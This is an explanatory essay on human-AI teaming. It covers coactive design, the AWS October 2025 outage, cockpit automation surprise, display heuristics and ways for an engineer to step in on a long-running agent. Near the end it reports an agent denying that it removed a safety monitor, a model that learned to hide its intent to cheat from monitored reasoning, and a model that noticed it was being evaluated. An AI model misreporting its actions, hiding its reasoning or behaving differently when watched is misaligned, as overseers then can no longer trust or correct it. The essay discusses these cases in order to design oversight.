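*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts with the dependencies. It defines capacity as everything a party needs to do an activity competently on its own, including knowledge, skills, time and battery power. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies. It is "hard" if the work can't be done without the other party, and "soft" if the other party's help is useful but not necessary, such as a warning that it is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they handle soft interdependence.

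The method has six steps:

1. Break the work into tasks, and list the capacities each task requires.
2. List everyone who could perform each task, and everyone who could support each performer.
3. Rate each performer and supporter with a color.
4. Find the routes, meaning the combinations of performer and supporters that could get the task done.
5. For each route worth keeping, work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.
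6. Build something that meets those requirements, then go through the table again to see what has changed.

The colors mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the task fails |
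| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a robot that the engineer Terrence Fong built. It could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. To help with that judgment, a person had to be able to see the obstacle (observability), and her answer had to change what the robot did (directability). She also had to be able to count on the robot to ask before it went ahead (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. A designer needs only enough of each property to support the chosen route, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

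The last step is necessary because a remedy can create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog to help navigate then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

### Results from the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where several of the method's developers worked, used it to prepare for the contest. In the first phase, held in simulation in 2013, a remote operator guided a humanoid robot over rough ground, drove it along a road and had it attach a hose to a spigot. The organizers delayed every signal by at least half a second. IHMC came first among 26 teams with 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

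The table affected where the team spent its nine months of preparation. Only the robot could carry out footsteps, because an operator's help with balance would come half a second too late, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so the team never wrote software to do that. Neither the robot nor the operator could position the hand reliably, so the team supported both.

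The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful one as a script and replaying it. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator couldn't check it during the replay. Letting the operator step through the script and preview each move didn't fix the problem, since any failure still meant starting over. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or switching to another approach.

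IHMC finished second in the two later phases, which used a physical robot. According to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the robot fell twice on the first day of the finals. It first fell on a steep step down because the operators hadn't realized that the step needed special walking settings. Haste and a software bug contributed to the second fall. On the second day, the team completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The main operator had a soft dependency on a co-pilot, who watched throughout and read out reminders from a checklist of mistakes made in practice.

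These results are encouraging, but they can't show how much the method contributed. IHMC also had excellent walking software, and the contest was a poor setting for controlled comparisons because it demanded rapid research and development, as *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) describes. Other teams did well with their own forms of shared control. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues built a robot that stopped when it detected a possible catastrophe and let a remote operator recover. It scored 14 out of 16 points in the finals without anyone physically intervening. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams and found that balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was among the features associated with better performance. That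 supports shared control in general more than it supports the color-coded table.

### Use with language-model agents

Work on language-model agents has so far produced mostly guidance and prototypes. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) recommends coactive design for people working with agents, but describes it as complex to put into practice. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), including one of coactive design's original developers, drew up guidelines for human-agent teams from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies. A test with ten other experts suggests that the guidelines can help prevent problems in workplace teams.

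*Designing better human-machine teams* describes a system from the research institute SRI in which a language model proposes teams and assigns tasks, and simulations help improve the result. SRI's researchers argue that filling in tables by hand is impractical for large teams because people can't keep track of all the variables. They found that designs from language models alone tended to do poorly on observability and directability, so they constrained the models with a shared "doctrine" known to every person and agent on the team. They have demonstrated the system and run a user study with SRI staff, but they haven't shown that its teams cope better in a real emergency.

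### What happened at AWS in October 2025

A cloud outage is a good test case for the table because both automation and people have a lot to do during one. One of the best documented outages hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted until the following afternoon. The automation was ordinary software rather than AI agents.

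It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, writes plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of another, the Enactor, apply them independently, so that the system can survive the loss of a copy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

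1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced newer plans. A second Enactor applied one and began deleting old plans.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty.
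5. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan.

The automation couldn't repair the record, so operators had to do it by hand. They identified the cause in 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had applied temporary fixes, which also repaired internal tools they needed for the recovery, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the DNS information.

Next, the system that manages AWS's physical servers, which had lost contact with many of them, tried to reconnect to all of those at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m., and the system had recovered by 5:28 a.m. Later that morning, automatic health checks were removing working equipment from service,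 so engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### A table for restoring a cloud service

Suppose a smaller company has a similar failure, in which its automation has written an empty address record and its server managers are overloaded. An on-call engineer works with two agents. The diagnosis agent can read logs and old configurations but can't change anything. The repair agent can change configurations but can't read logs from other parts of the system. With these permissions, at most one agent could perform any given task. The ratings are invented and describe the team before any redesign.

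| Task | Capacities needed | Engineer performs | Agents supporting her | Agent performs | Others supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Read logs from every service; work out which failure came first | Yellow | Diagnosis yellow; repair red | Diagnosis yellow | Engineer yellow; repair red |
| Stop the faulty automation | Permission to stop it; knowledge of what else relies on it | Green | Diagnosis green; repair red | Repair orange | Engineer orange; diagnosis yellow |
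| Choose a configuration to restore | Past versions; current state of the servers | Yellow | Diagnosis yellow; repair red | Diagnosis yellow | Engineer yellow; repair red |
| Write the corrected record | Permission; a working sign-in; accuracy | Yellow | Diagnosis yellow; repair green | Repair green | Engineer red; diagnosis green |
| Restart the server managers | Permission; judgment of how much load they can take | Yellow | Diagnosis yellow; repair red | Repair red | None |
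| Confirm that customers can connect | Tests from outside; knowledge of what customers do | Yellow | Diagnosis yellow; repair red | Diagnosis yellow | Engineer yellow; repair red |

Under a Fitts list, the diagnosis agent might choose the configuration because it can compare hundreds of old versions in seconds. But the agent may not know that a technician removed three servers for repair yesterday. The engineer knows this but could easily misread a 400-line file at three in the morning. The agent and the engineer are both yellow, but for different reasons, so each can catch the other's mistakes.

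If the company chooses the route in which the diagnosis agent proposes a version and the engineer checks it, the requirements follow:

- **Observe:** The engineer can see how the proposed version differs from the last one that worked. The agent can see which servers are out of service.
- **Predict:** The engineer can count on the repair agent to write nothing until she approves.
- **Direct:** The engineer can edit the proposal or pick another version, and the repair agent will use her choice.

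There is also a dependency between the two agents. The repair agent has to confirm at the moment it writes that the approved version is still the right one, because the engineer may have changed her mind. AWS's first Enactor made that check only once, at the start.

### Adding a second route

Only the engineer can restart the server managers. The diagnosis agent can help her, but if she is asleep or busy with another failure, nobody can do the job.

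The job is also easy to get wrong. Suppose a manager handles 50 requests a second, each request expires after 120 seconds, and 10,000 are waiting. A new request will wait 200 seconds, so it will expire before the manager reaches it, and its retry will go to the back of the same queue. The manager can work all night without handling any request in time. If someone clears the queue and keeps it below 6,000, the manager can reach requests before they expire.

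The company can turn that reasoning into a second route by writing a procedure, giving the repair agent permission to restart managers in small batches, and having it practice on a copy of the system. The repair agent's rating might then rise from red to yellow, with the diagnosis agent and the engineer both rated yellow as supporters. The diagnosis agent would have to report the queue length after each batch. The engineer would need to know that the repair agent will stop if the queue grows, and be able to change the batch size or halt the work. AWS is taking a related step by building tests of how its server-management system recovers.

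If the agent needs the engineer's approval to begin, both routes still depend on her being awake. The company could let the agent restart the first few managers without approval, or let a second engineer approve. Where no second performer is possible, as with the robot's footsteps, the company can only make the single route as reliable as possible.

### How the method goes wrong

The ratings are judgments, and people may rate an agent too highly because they are proud of it or have seen it work only under normal conditions. An agent that has written a record correctly in a hundred routine updates may deserve green for routine updates but at most yellow for updates during an outage. Ratings also go out of date when a company changes the model behind an agent.

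Designers can overrate supporters too. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, so adding a supporter doesn't necessarily make the work more reliable. A team can also do well under normal conditions without ever using the support its table lists for when things go wrong. *Who Is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people and agents relied on each other in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found that agents that earned high scores often did so with consistently little interdependence.

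Some dependencies appear only in a crisis. In the cloud table, the engineer and the repair agent look like separate routes for writing the corrected record. Suppose the engineer would fail in 20 percent of incidents and the agent in 10 percent. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in only 2 percent of incidents. But if they sign in through the same service, which relies on the broken record and is down in 10 percent of incidents, both fail in about 12 percent (10 percent from the sign-in, plus 2 percent of the remaining 90 percent).

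AWS had several problems of this kind. The failure broke internal tools that the recovery depended on and kept some customers from signing in to the management console. Its customer support site switched to another region as planned, but blocked legitimate users because a system that looks up account details was returning invalid responses. A designer can look for such dependencies by listing what each tool in the table needs to run, including the sign-in and the chat channel, and checking which of those the failure would disable.

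Timing is harder to capture. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) criticizes studies of interdependence for assuming that task boundaries are fixed and neglecting how dependencies change during the work. A table listing three Enactors as green performers would have looked reassuring but missed the fault, which lay in the order in which two of them acted. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) proposes a method for analyzing interactions early in design, and treats the person and the machine as separate decision loops that may run at very different speeds. For the cloud team, that would mean asking what happens if the repair agent acts on an approval the engineer gave ten minutes earlier.

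Keeping spare routes also takes money and attention, because someone has to maintain the permissions, update the procedure and practice. If a manual route takes 16 hours of practice a year and the team needs it once every five years, each use requires 80 hours of practice. That is worthwhile if the route prevents a day-long outage, but wasteful if it saves ten minutes. Usage figures alone can be misleading. In IHMC's simulated hose runs, the operator used a convenient virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and controlled the joints one by one for the rest. Johnson and colleagues report that without those joint-by-joint commands, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

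Spare routes can also interfere with each other. AWS ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but this collision couldn't have happened with a single Enactor. A company that gives its repair agent a second way to restart servers therefore needs to decide what the agent does if the engineer has already started restarting them.

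## Showing people what the agent is doing and where it may fail

Designers can use a map of dependencies to work out who needs to see what. In the cloud company's table, for example, the engineer needed to see how a proposed configuration differed from the last one that worked. An agent that runs for hours needs a much fuller display, because the engineer checks it only occasionally and may have only a minute to work out what has happened since the last check.

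Take an agent that copies a company's 12 million customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. It starts at 8 p.m., copies 20,000 records a minute and should finish at 6 a.m. It copies them with small programs called workers, starting with 4 and adding more as needed, up to a limit of 32. At midnight the engineer in charge should be able to see six things:

| What she needs to see | In the overnight copy |
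|---|---|
| Current goal | Copy every record, then check the copy |
| State | 4.8 million records copied |
| Reason for acting | It added workers because the existing ones had slowed down |
| Next action | Add more workers if they slow down further |
| Remaining authority | It is running 16 workers out of a possible 32 |
| Mismatch with the world | It assumes that nobody can edit the old database, but somebody can |

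Remaining authority is how much further the agent can go before it reaches the limit of its permissions or abilities. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) gives a similar list for airline autopilots and adds whether the incoming data are valid and how the crew can intervene. The list also covers flights where the automation worked as designed but the crew still got into trouble because they only partly understood or misunderstood what it was doing.

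The agent can fill in the first five rows from its own records. The last row is much harder, because an agent that detects an error in its information will usually correct it. In this case, the agent confirmed at 8 p.m. that the old database was closed to changes. At 11:04 p.m., a support engineer reopened it so that the call center could fix an order, and the call center has been editing records ever since. The agent checks its work by counting records, and the counts still match because edits don't change the number of records.

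The engineer can also be wrong. Woods's diagram of possible mismatches includes the machine's model, changes in the world, and the person's model of both. If the engineer closed the database herself, a label reading "source closed" will look right to her, and she will make the same mistake as the agent.

### Automation surprise

Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from airline cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots describing incidents kept asking the same questions: what is it doing now, why did it do that, what will it do next, and how did I get into this mode? (A mode is a setting that changes how the automation responds to the same input.) Woods and Sarter also quote a 1995 joke that defines an agent as a program whose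 interface is so obscure that users must treat it as a quirky but powerful person.

They call the experience behind these questions automation surprise. It usually develops like this:

1. A pilot enters something that would be right in another mode, or the system changes mode by itself.
2. The crew's idea of what the automation will do no longer matches what it is set up to do.
3. Nobody notices from the displays.
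4. The plane does something unexpected, such as flying straight through the altitude where it should have leveled off.

Crews generally discovered the mismatch late, from the plane's behavior, when they might have little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction and gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next, and the crew didn't fully understand how it worked. Long-running agents are also designed to act without an immediately preceding instruction.

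The displays did show the current mode, but in small labels that pilots said they had to stare at to catch a change. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish between whether data is available and how observable a system is, which depends on how much mental work interpreting the data takes. They consider a display good if it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. A scrolling log of the overnight copy would make all the data available, but it would not do this for a tired engineer at midnight.

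Most of these breakdowns did no harm, partly because crews had learned to work around the automation. Some airlines avoided certain features, and training managers said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Accident counts therefore understate how often people lose track of what a machine is doing. They could also understate the problem at a company whose engineers have quietly stopped giving an agent certain jobs.

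### Silent compensation

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss of power would have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

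An autopilot can similarly hide the effects of ice building up on the wings. In 2006 an American Eagle Saab 340 was climbing through icing conditions in California when its autopilot shut off, and the plane lost 5,000 feet before the pilots regained control, according to AIN's *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents* (2009). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that turboprop pilots fly by hand in icing conditions except during short periods of high workload. A pilot holding the controls can feel the plane getting harder to fly.

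Rules like this are a weak substitute for a display because they rely on a busy person to remember them. NTSB's *Flying in Icing Conditions?* describes a plane whose handbook told pilots to disconnect the autopilot every 10 minutes in ice, to check whether it was holding the plane against a growing imbalance. The pilot didn't do so, flew more than 30 knots below the minimum speed for icing, and lost control. Regulators have also tried hardware. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration made operators of the Mitsubishi MU-2 install a device that disconnects the autopilot before it can raise the nose until the plane stalls. That forces the pilot to take over, though it doesn't tell her what has been going wrong. (Late handovers are a problem in their own right.)

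Norman imagines the captain giving the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and wondered why. The cockpit had no equivalent warning. The autopilot's corrections were visible because it moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, but a slowly turning wheel is easy to miss. In a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987, nobody noticed the tilted wheel until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replication, the flight engineer also missed the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

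In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts and received no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the first officer couldn't tell from the silence that anything was wrong. An agent's screen can mislead people in the same way if it shows "Running" all night, even after the work has stopped. Showing the time and number of the last record copied would be better, because they stop changing when the work stops.

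Norman concluded that the automation of his day was at an awkward intermediate level, because it could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or talk about its difficulties as a colleague would. He thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one kind of unusual correction, but nobody knew how to make it notice the next problem, in a different system. Language-model agents have changed this considerably, since they can read their own records and comment on a trend that nobody programmed them to look for. But Norman also pointed out that designers leave out feedback because the machine works without it, and the same applies to an agent that can finish a task without telling anyone how hard it was.

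### Alarms that come too early or too late

The overnight copy has a problem similar to icing. Each worker slows down as the new database grows, so the agent has to double the number of workers every two hours to keep the copy running at the same speed.

| Time | Workers | Records copied per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 4 | 20,000 |
| 10 p.m. | 8 | 20,000 |
| Midnight | 16 | 20,000 |
| 2 a.m. | 32 (the limit) | 20,000 |
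| 4 a.m. | 32 | 10,000 |

The progress bar moves exactly as planned until 2 a.m., when the agent still has 4.8 million records to copy. After that, its speed halves every two hours. If that continued, the agent would only ever copy about 3.5 million of the remaining records, and the job would never get past 89 percent.

Suppose the engineer sets an alarm for when the speed drops below 15,000 records a minute. It will go off at about 2:50 a.m., nearly an hour after the agent has run out of workers. If she sets it for when the agent uses more than 6 workers instead, it will go off at about 9:10 p.m. But the agent often needs 7 workers for a while on nights when nothing is wrong, so she will soon learn to ignore the alarm.

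A threshold in between doesn't solve the problem, because how much warning it gives depends on how fast things are getting worse. On this night, an alarm at 24 workers would go off 50 minutes before the limit is reached. If the number of workers needed were doubling every 10 minutes, the same alarm would give her about 4 minutes.

Woods and Sarter found the same fault in simple cockpit alarms, which often came too late or too early. They wanted feedback to build up gradually and to show when the automation is having trouble or taking extreme action, and when two systems are competing for the same control. For the overnight copy, a graph could always show the number of workers. A quiet note at midnight could give the projected time of reaching the limit, and the engineer's phone could ring an hour before that time. She should still keep the speed alarm, since a disk that fails outright gives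 no trend to project.

Adding an alarm after each incident tends to make things worse. Woods and Sarter warned that this would give crews more data but not better feedback. Rayo and colleagues recently re-analyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. According to Woods's summary, they found that too many alerts could hide the cues a crew needed to diagnose a problem, and that false alerts could prompt crews to do the wrong thing.

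### Fourteen heuristics for joint activity

Designers therefore have to plan the display as a whole. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen heuristics for doing so. While ordinary usability guidelines help designers make a product easy and efficient to use, these heuristics are meant to support the thinking that people and machines have to do together: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating.

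Jalaeian and colleagues turned a review of 120 articles into a list of requirements for machines. Eight practitioners used the list to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised it based on their comments. The researchers then trained thirteen other practitioners, who each evaluated two technologies. These practitioners rated each technology on every heuristic in the list from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), gave a reason for each rating, and could comment on the wording. The researchers looked for common themes in these responses and revised the list again.

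The three heuristics on adaptability are mainly about who has control. The other eleven apply to the screen for the overnight copy. In the original design, the screen has a green "Running" label, a progress bar, an estimated finish time, a log and the speed alarm.

| Heuristic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable and distinguishable signals | Every message makes the same chime | Routine messages are silent; a slowdown and a question sound different |
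| Emergent patterns | Speed and number of workers appear on separate pages | One graph shows both, so a flat line above a climbing one reveals the strain |
| Dimensions that match real complexity and uncertainty | A light is green or red | The graph is always visible, and its forecast widens with time |
| Data in context | "16 workers" | "16 workers. Normal for this job: 4 to 7. Limit: 32" |
| Big picture and details | The bar and the log have no connection | Each section of the bar opens to show its own records |
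| Fluid shifts between perspectives | She looks up a record separately in three tools | Selecting a record shows the old version, the new version and the agent's actions side by side |
| Global explanations | Nothing shows what the agent can read | A panel lists the data it uses and warns that counts cannot reveal edits |
| Local explanations | "Workers added" | "Added 8 workers: each now copies 1,250 records a minute, down from 5,000" |
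| Clear modes and mode changes | "Running" covers both copying and checking | "Copying. Checking begins after the last record" |
| Predictable behavior | "Done at 6 a.m." | "Worker limit at about 2 a.m., then slower. May not finish" |
| Anomaly and misalignment | "Source closed" | "Agent assumes source closed (checked 8 p.m.). Database shows 212 edits since 11:04 p.m." |

The redesigned screen would let the engineer catch both problems at midnight. She could find out why the workers are slowing down while the agent still has 16 in reserve, and ask the call center to stop editing.

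The row on context is useful and takes up very little space. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner in the hospital whose resting heart rate is so low that it keeps setting off an alarm. A nurse who can see the runner's normal rate next to the current one knows at once that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient.

Misalignment is the most demanding heuristic, because the display has to reveal that the automation is working from wrong information, even when it can't detect the error. The new screen puts the agent's assumption next to a reading from the database, and the engineer, not the software, notices that they conflict. This works only because a designer considered that the closed database might change. A team can go further by having the agent list the assumptions its plan depends on, then finding an independent reading for each one that would have serious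 consequences if wrong. No display can reveal every error, because it will still omit assumptions that neither the agent nor the team has thought of.

The new screen also shows much more information. The heuristics call for organizing data without reducing them, which is sensible if nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, but an engineer with six agents would have six of these screens. Students at Ohio State's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) found in a simulation that people had difficulty monitoring several self-flying aircraft at once, according to CSEL's *Alicia Fernandes presented about the use of MBSE for AAM*.

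It is still unclear whether following the heuristics leads to better outcomes. The two rounds of feedback helped make the list usable, but even when practitioners agree that a screen follows a heuristic, its users may not catch more faults. Jalaeian and colleagues call for testing the heuristics in practice. A reasonable test would be to give some engineers the old screen and others the new one, plant a fault that no panel was designed to reveal, and time how long each group takes to notice it. Explanations also need testing, because an explanation that people like may not improve their decisions.

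### "What's next" diagrams

The pilots' question about what comes next is particularly hard to answer when several programs are running. Woods and Sarter thought cockpit displays mostly showed the current setup, but crews also needed to see which transitions were coming and when. They cited the moving map as a good example, because a pilot can see at a glance where the plane is heading. They found it much harder to design an equivalent for climbs and descents.

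Woods now proposes "what's next" diagrams, which track what a group of software agents will do next, given everything else going on. According to CSEL, where Abigail Post wrote a 2024 paper on the method, the diagrams are organized around events. They help designers judge whether the cues available to a person at each point would let her predict accurately what comes next, and whether she could later make sense of what had happened. Designers can use them on a system that doesn't exist yet or on a past accident.

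A designer might trace the overnight copy forward from midnight. The company's backup program begins at 1 a.m. and uses the same disk as the new database, so the workers will slow down more sharply, the agent will add workers faster, and it will reach its limit before 2 a.m. At 3 a.m. a billing agent starts sending invoices from whatever is in the new database by then. Each program is doing what its owner expects, but the agent's screen would show neither the backup nor the billing run. The designer would then ask at each step what the engineer could see that would lead her to expect the next one. At 1 a.m. she could see nothing that would, so the screen needs a timeline that includes both programs.

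This matters more as companies set agents to watch other agents. In the re-analysis of 18 aviation events, automated systems sometimes masked the misbehavior of other automated systems, and the crew could be unsure which system controlled what. But Woods notes that the method has custom-made examples and no tools yet that work at the scale of a large system. Agents that improvise will also be harder to diagram than an autopilot with a fixed set of modes, so designers may have to settle for showing the limits on what an agent could do next.

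### Logs, summaries and written reasoning

Language-model agents leave much more readable material than an autopilot does. The simplest is a log of actions, such as the commands an agent ran and the files it changed. The log is good evidence of what the agent did if another system records it where the agent can't alter it. But it doesn't include the agent's reasons, and it is long. An agent that acts every 10 seconds for 10 hours leaves 3,600 entries, which would take an engineer 5 hours to read at 5 seconds each.

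A summary is shorter than the log, but its writer decides what to include. An agent that summarizes its own work can leave out what it did wrong, and OpenAI has already had an agent deny removing a safety monitor. A second model that works only from the log should be less likely to hide the first one's mistakes, though it may still leave out the extra workers because they look routine. Linking each statement in the summary to the log entries behind it lets the engineer spot-check the summary. She should also check some entries that it doesn't mention, because the links can't show her what is missing.

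Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is the most direct explanation available of their actions. An agent might write that it will skip a slow check because the counts already match, and the engineer can then object. But this reasoning is useful evidence only as long as training doesn't teach the model to hide things from its readers.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to. The model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes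 in its reasoning.

A company that adapts a model for its own use could cause the same problem by rewarding reasoning that reads well. The result also means that if the agent writes that it is skipping a check, it very probably is, but the engineer learns fairly little when the reasoning doesn't mention skipping one. In that case, she should look in the log to see whether the check ran.

### Reading a model's internal activity

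Researchers are also trying to read the processing that a model doesn't write down. A language model represents words internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning these numbers into ordinary text. A supervisor could in principle read this text, whereas only specialists could interpret the results of earlier tools.

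*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, reports that on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, the decoded text indicated that the model had registered that it was being evaluated. This matters for testing because the agent may behave differently in real use. The commentary also warns that decoded text can contain false claims and depends on which layer of the network researchers examine. It recommends confirming a repeated theme by other means before treating it as a finding. It raises the same worry as the OpenAI experiment, that a model rewarded for harmless-looking activations might learn to produce them. An engineer could reasonably treat a readout as a reason to examine a run more closely, but would still need to read the log.

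Even a perfect readout would show only what the agent believes about the world, and those beliefs may be wrong. At midnight, the copying agent's log, written reasoning and activations could all accurately reflect its belief that the old database was closed. The engineer would still need the database's own record of edits to find out that it was open.

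## Redirecting the agent and taking over from it

At midnight, the engineer in charge of the overnight copy sees that the workers are slowing down and that somebody has reopened the old database. If she can only stop the agent, she has to either tolerate both problems or halt a job that is mostly going well. Designers therefore need to give her several ways to step in, from a small correction to a full takeover.

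### Seven ways to step in

The table lists forms of direction from lightest to heaviest. Each worker copies records in batches of 2,500, which take two minutes at midnight. The other times are rough guesses.

| Form | In the overnight copy | What she must know | Time to take effect | State of the work afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a priority | Copy customers with open orders first | Which customers matter most tonight | Two minutes, at the next batch | The copy continues in a new order |
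| Set a limit | Use no more than 24 workers | What else needs the disk | Seconds | The copy continues but may finish later |
| Amend the plan | Recopy every record edited since 11:04 p.m. | Which later steps depend on the change | Five minutes, to read the revised plan | Nothing lost; one more step to do |
| Pause | Finish the current batches, then wait | What gets worse while the agent waits | Up to two minutes | Whole batches and a saved place |
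| Take one task | She investigates the slow workers while the agent copies | What the agent has tried, and where its part ends | Ten minutes | Two parties changing the same system |
| Take everything | She runs the copy with her own commands | Every unfinished step | Fifteen minutes or more | As clear as the agent's notes |
| Shut down | End the agent and its workers | How to stop both, and what they leave behind | Seconds | Up to 16 unfinished batches |

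Amending the plan is the best way to handle the open database, because the agent can keep copying while it adds the missing step. Limiting the workers to 24 would leave some of the disk for the backup program, but the copy would start to slow down at about 1:10 a.m. instead of 2 a.m. She may not work that out at midnight, so the agent should show her the effect before she confirms the change.

Pausing the agent carries a risk, because the call center is making about 230 edits an hour and the new database falls further behind while the agent waits. Some work, such as flying a plane, can't be paused at all while people think.

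Shutting the agent down takes very little knowledge but can leave the most to clean up. With 16 workers running, up to 40,000 records could be in unfinished batches. The workers are also separate programs, so they may keep running after the agent that started them stops. Designers can deal with both problems in advance by making the database accept each batch whole or not at all, and by providing one command that stops the agent and everything it started.

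### How assertive the machine should be

Machines also redirect people, by warning them, delaying their work or acting in their place. Three of the fourteen heuristics from Jalaeian and colleagues concern this balance of control. Under one of them, minimum viable technology assertiveness, designers should use forceful interjections sparingly, because misleading ones can badly degrade a person's performance. The heuristic includes a scale of seven degrees of assertiveness. In the examples below, the engineer is about to move customers to the new database at 6 a.m., and the call center's edits are missing from it.

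| Degree | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows nothing about the edits |
| Displaying | Lists the number of missing edits among other figures |
| Highlighting | Turns that number red |
| Recommending | Suggests recopying the edited records first |
| Interrupting | Makes her acknowledge the missing edits before she continues |
| Hard stop | Blocks the move until the two databases match |
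| Takeover | Recopies the records and moves the customers itself |

How forcefully the software should intervene depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose that moving customers too early causes 300 minutes of repairs, and that a mistaken hard stop causes 60 minutes of delay. A mistaken interruption takes only one minute, but the person being warned dismisses one in five correct interruptions without reading them. If the warning is right 30 percent of the time, a hard stop saves an average of 48 minutes per warning and an interruption saves about 71. The hard stop is better only when the warning is right more than about half the time.

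Jalaeian and colleagues class any technology that filters information or draws inferences, including all AI, as at least moderately assertive. An agent's summary of the night's work therefore steers the engineer, even though it looks neutral.

The next heuristic is to defer to people. Users are responsible for what the system produces, so they must be able to take full control of it, and its output must not unduly sway their judgment. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The engineer could have full permissions and still approve whatever the agent proposes. One remedy is to have her write down what she thinks is slowing the workers before she sees the agent's diagnosis.

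The last of the three, adjustable involvement, requires that people can take on more or less of the work as it proceeds, and do so fast enough to keep up with it. An engineer watching six copies at once may be able to override each of them but have no time to do it. Jalaeian and colleagues point out that she will still be held responsible for actions she can't control. They also want people to be able to complete the task, if necessary, without full use of the automation. Nobody can copy 12 million records by hand, but the company can come close to meeting this requirement by keeping the old database ready to serve customers for another day.

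Pilots have raised the same concern about crowded airspace. Rosenkrans (2012) reports in *Top-Level Automation* that one attendee at a pilots' safety forum feared planes would eventually fly so close together that no human could safely turn one off its programmed path. He asked whether that wasn't the most brittle system imaginable. A company can end up in a similar position by promising customers deadlines that only its agents can meet.

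### The Boeing 737 MAX

Jalaeian and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as their example of automation that doesn't yield to human control. The plane's automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people. The official investigations confirm this, but they also show that the crews had two ways to override the automation and that the problem was how those overrides worked.

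The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane was at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps in, and a high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it.

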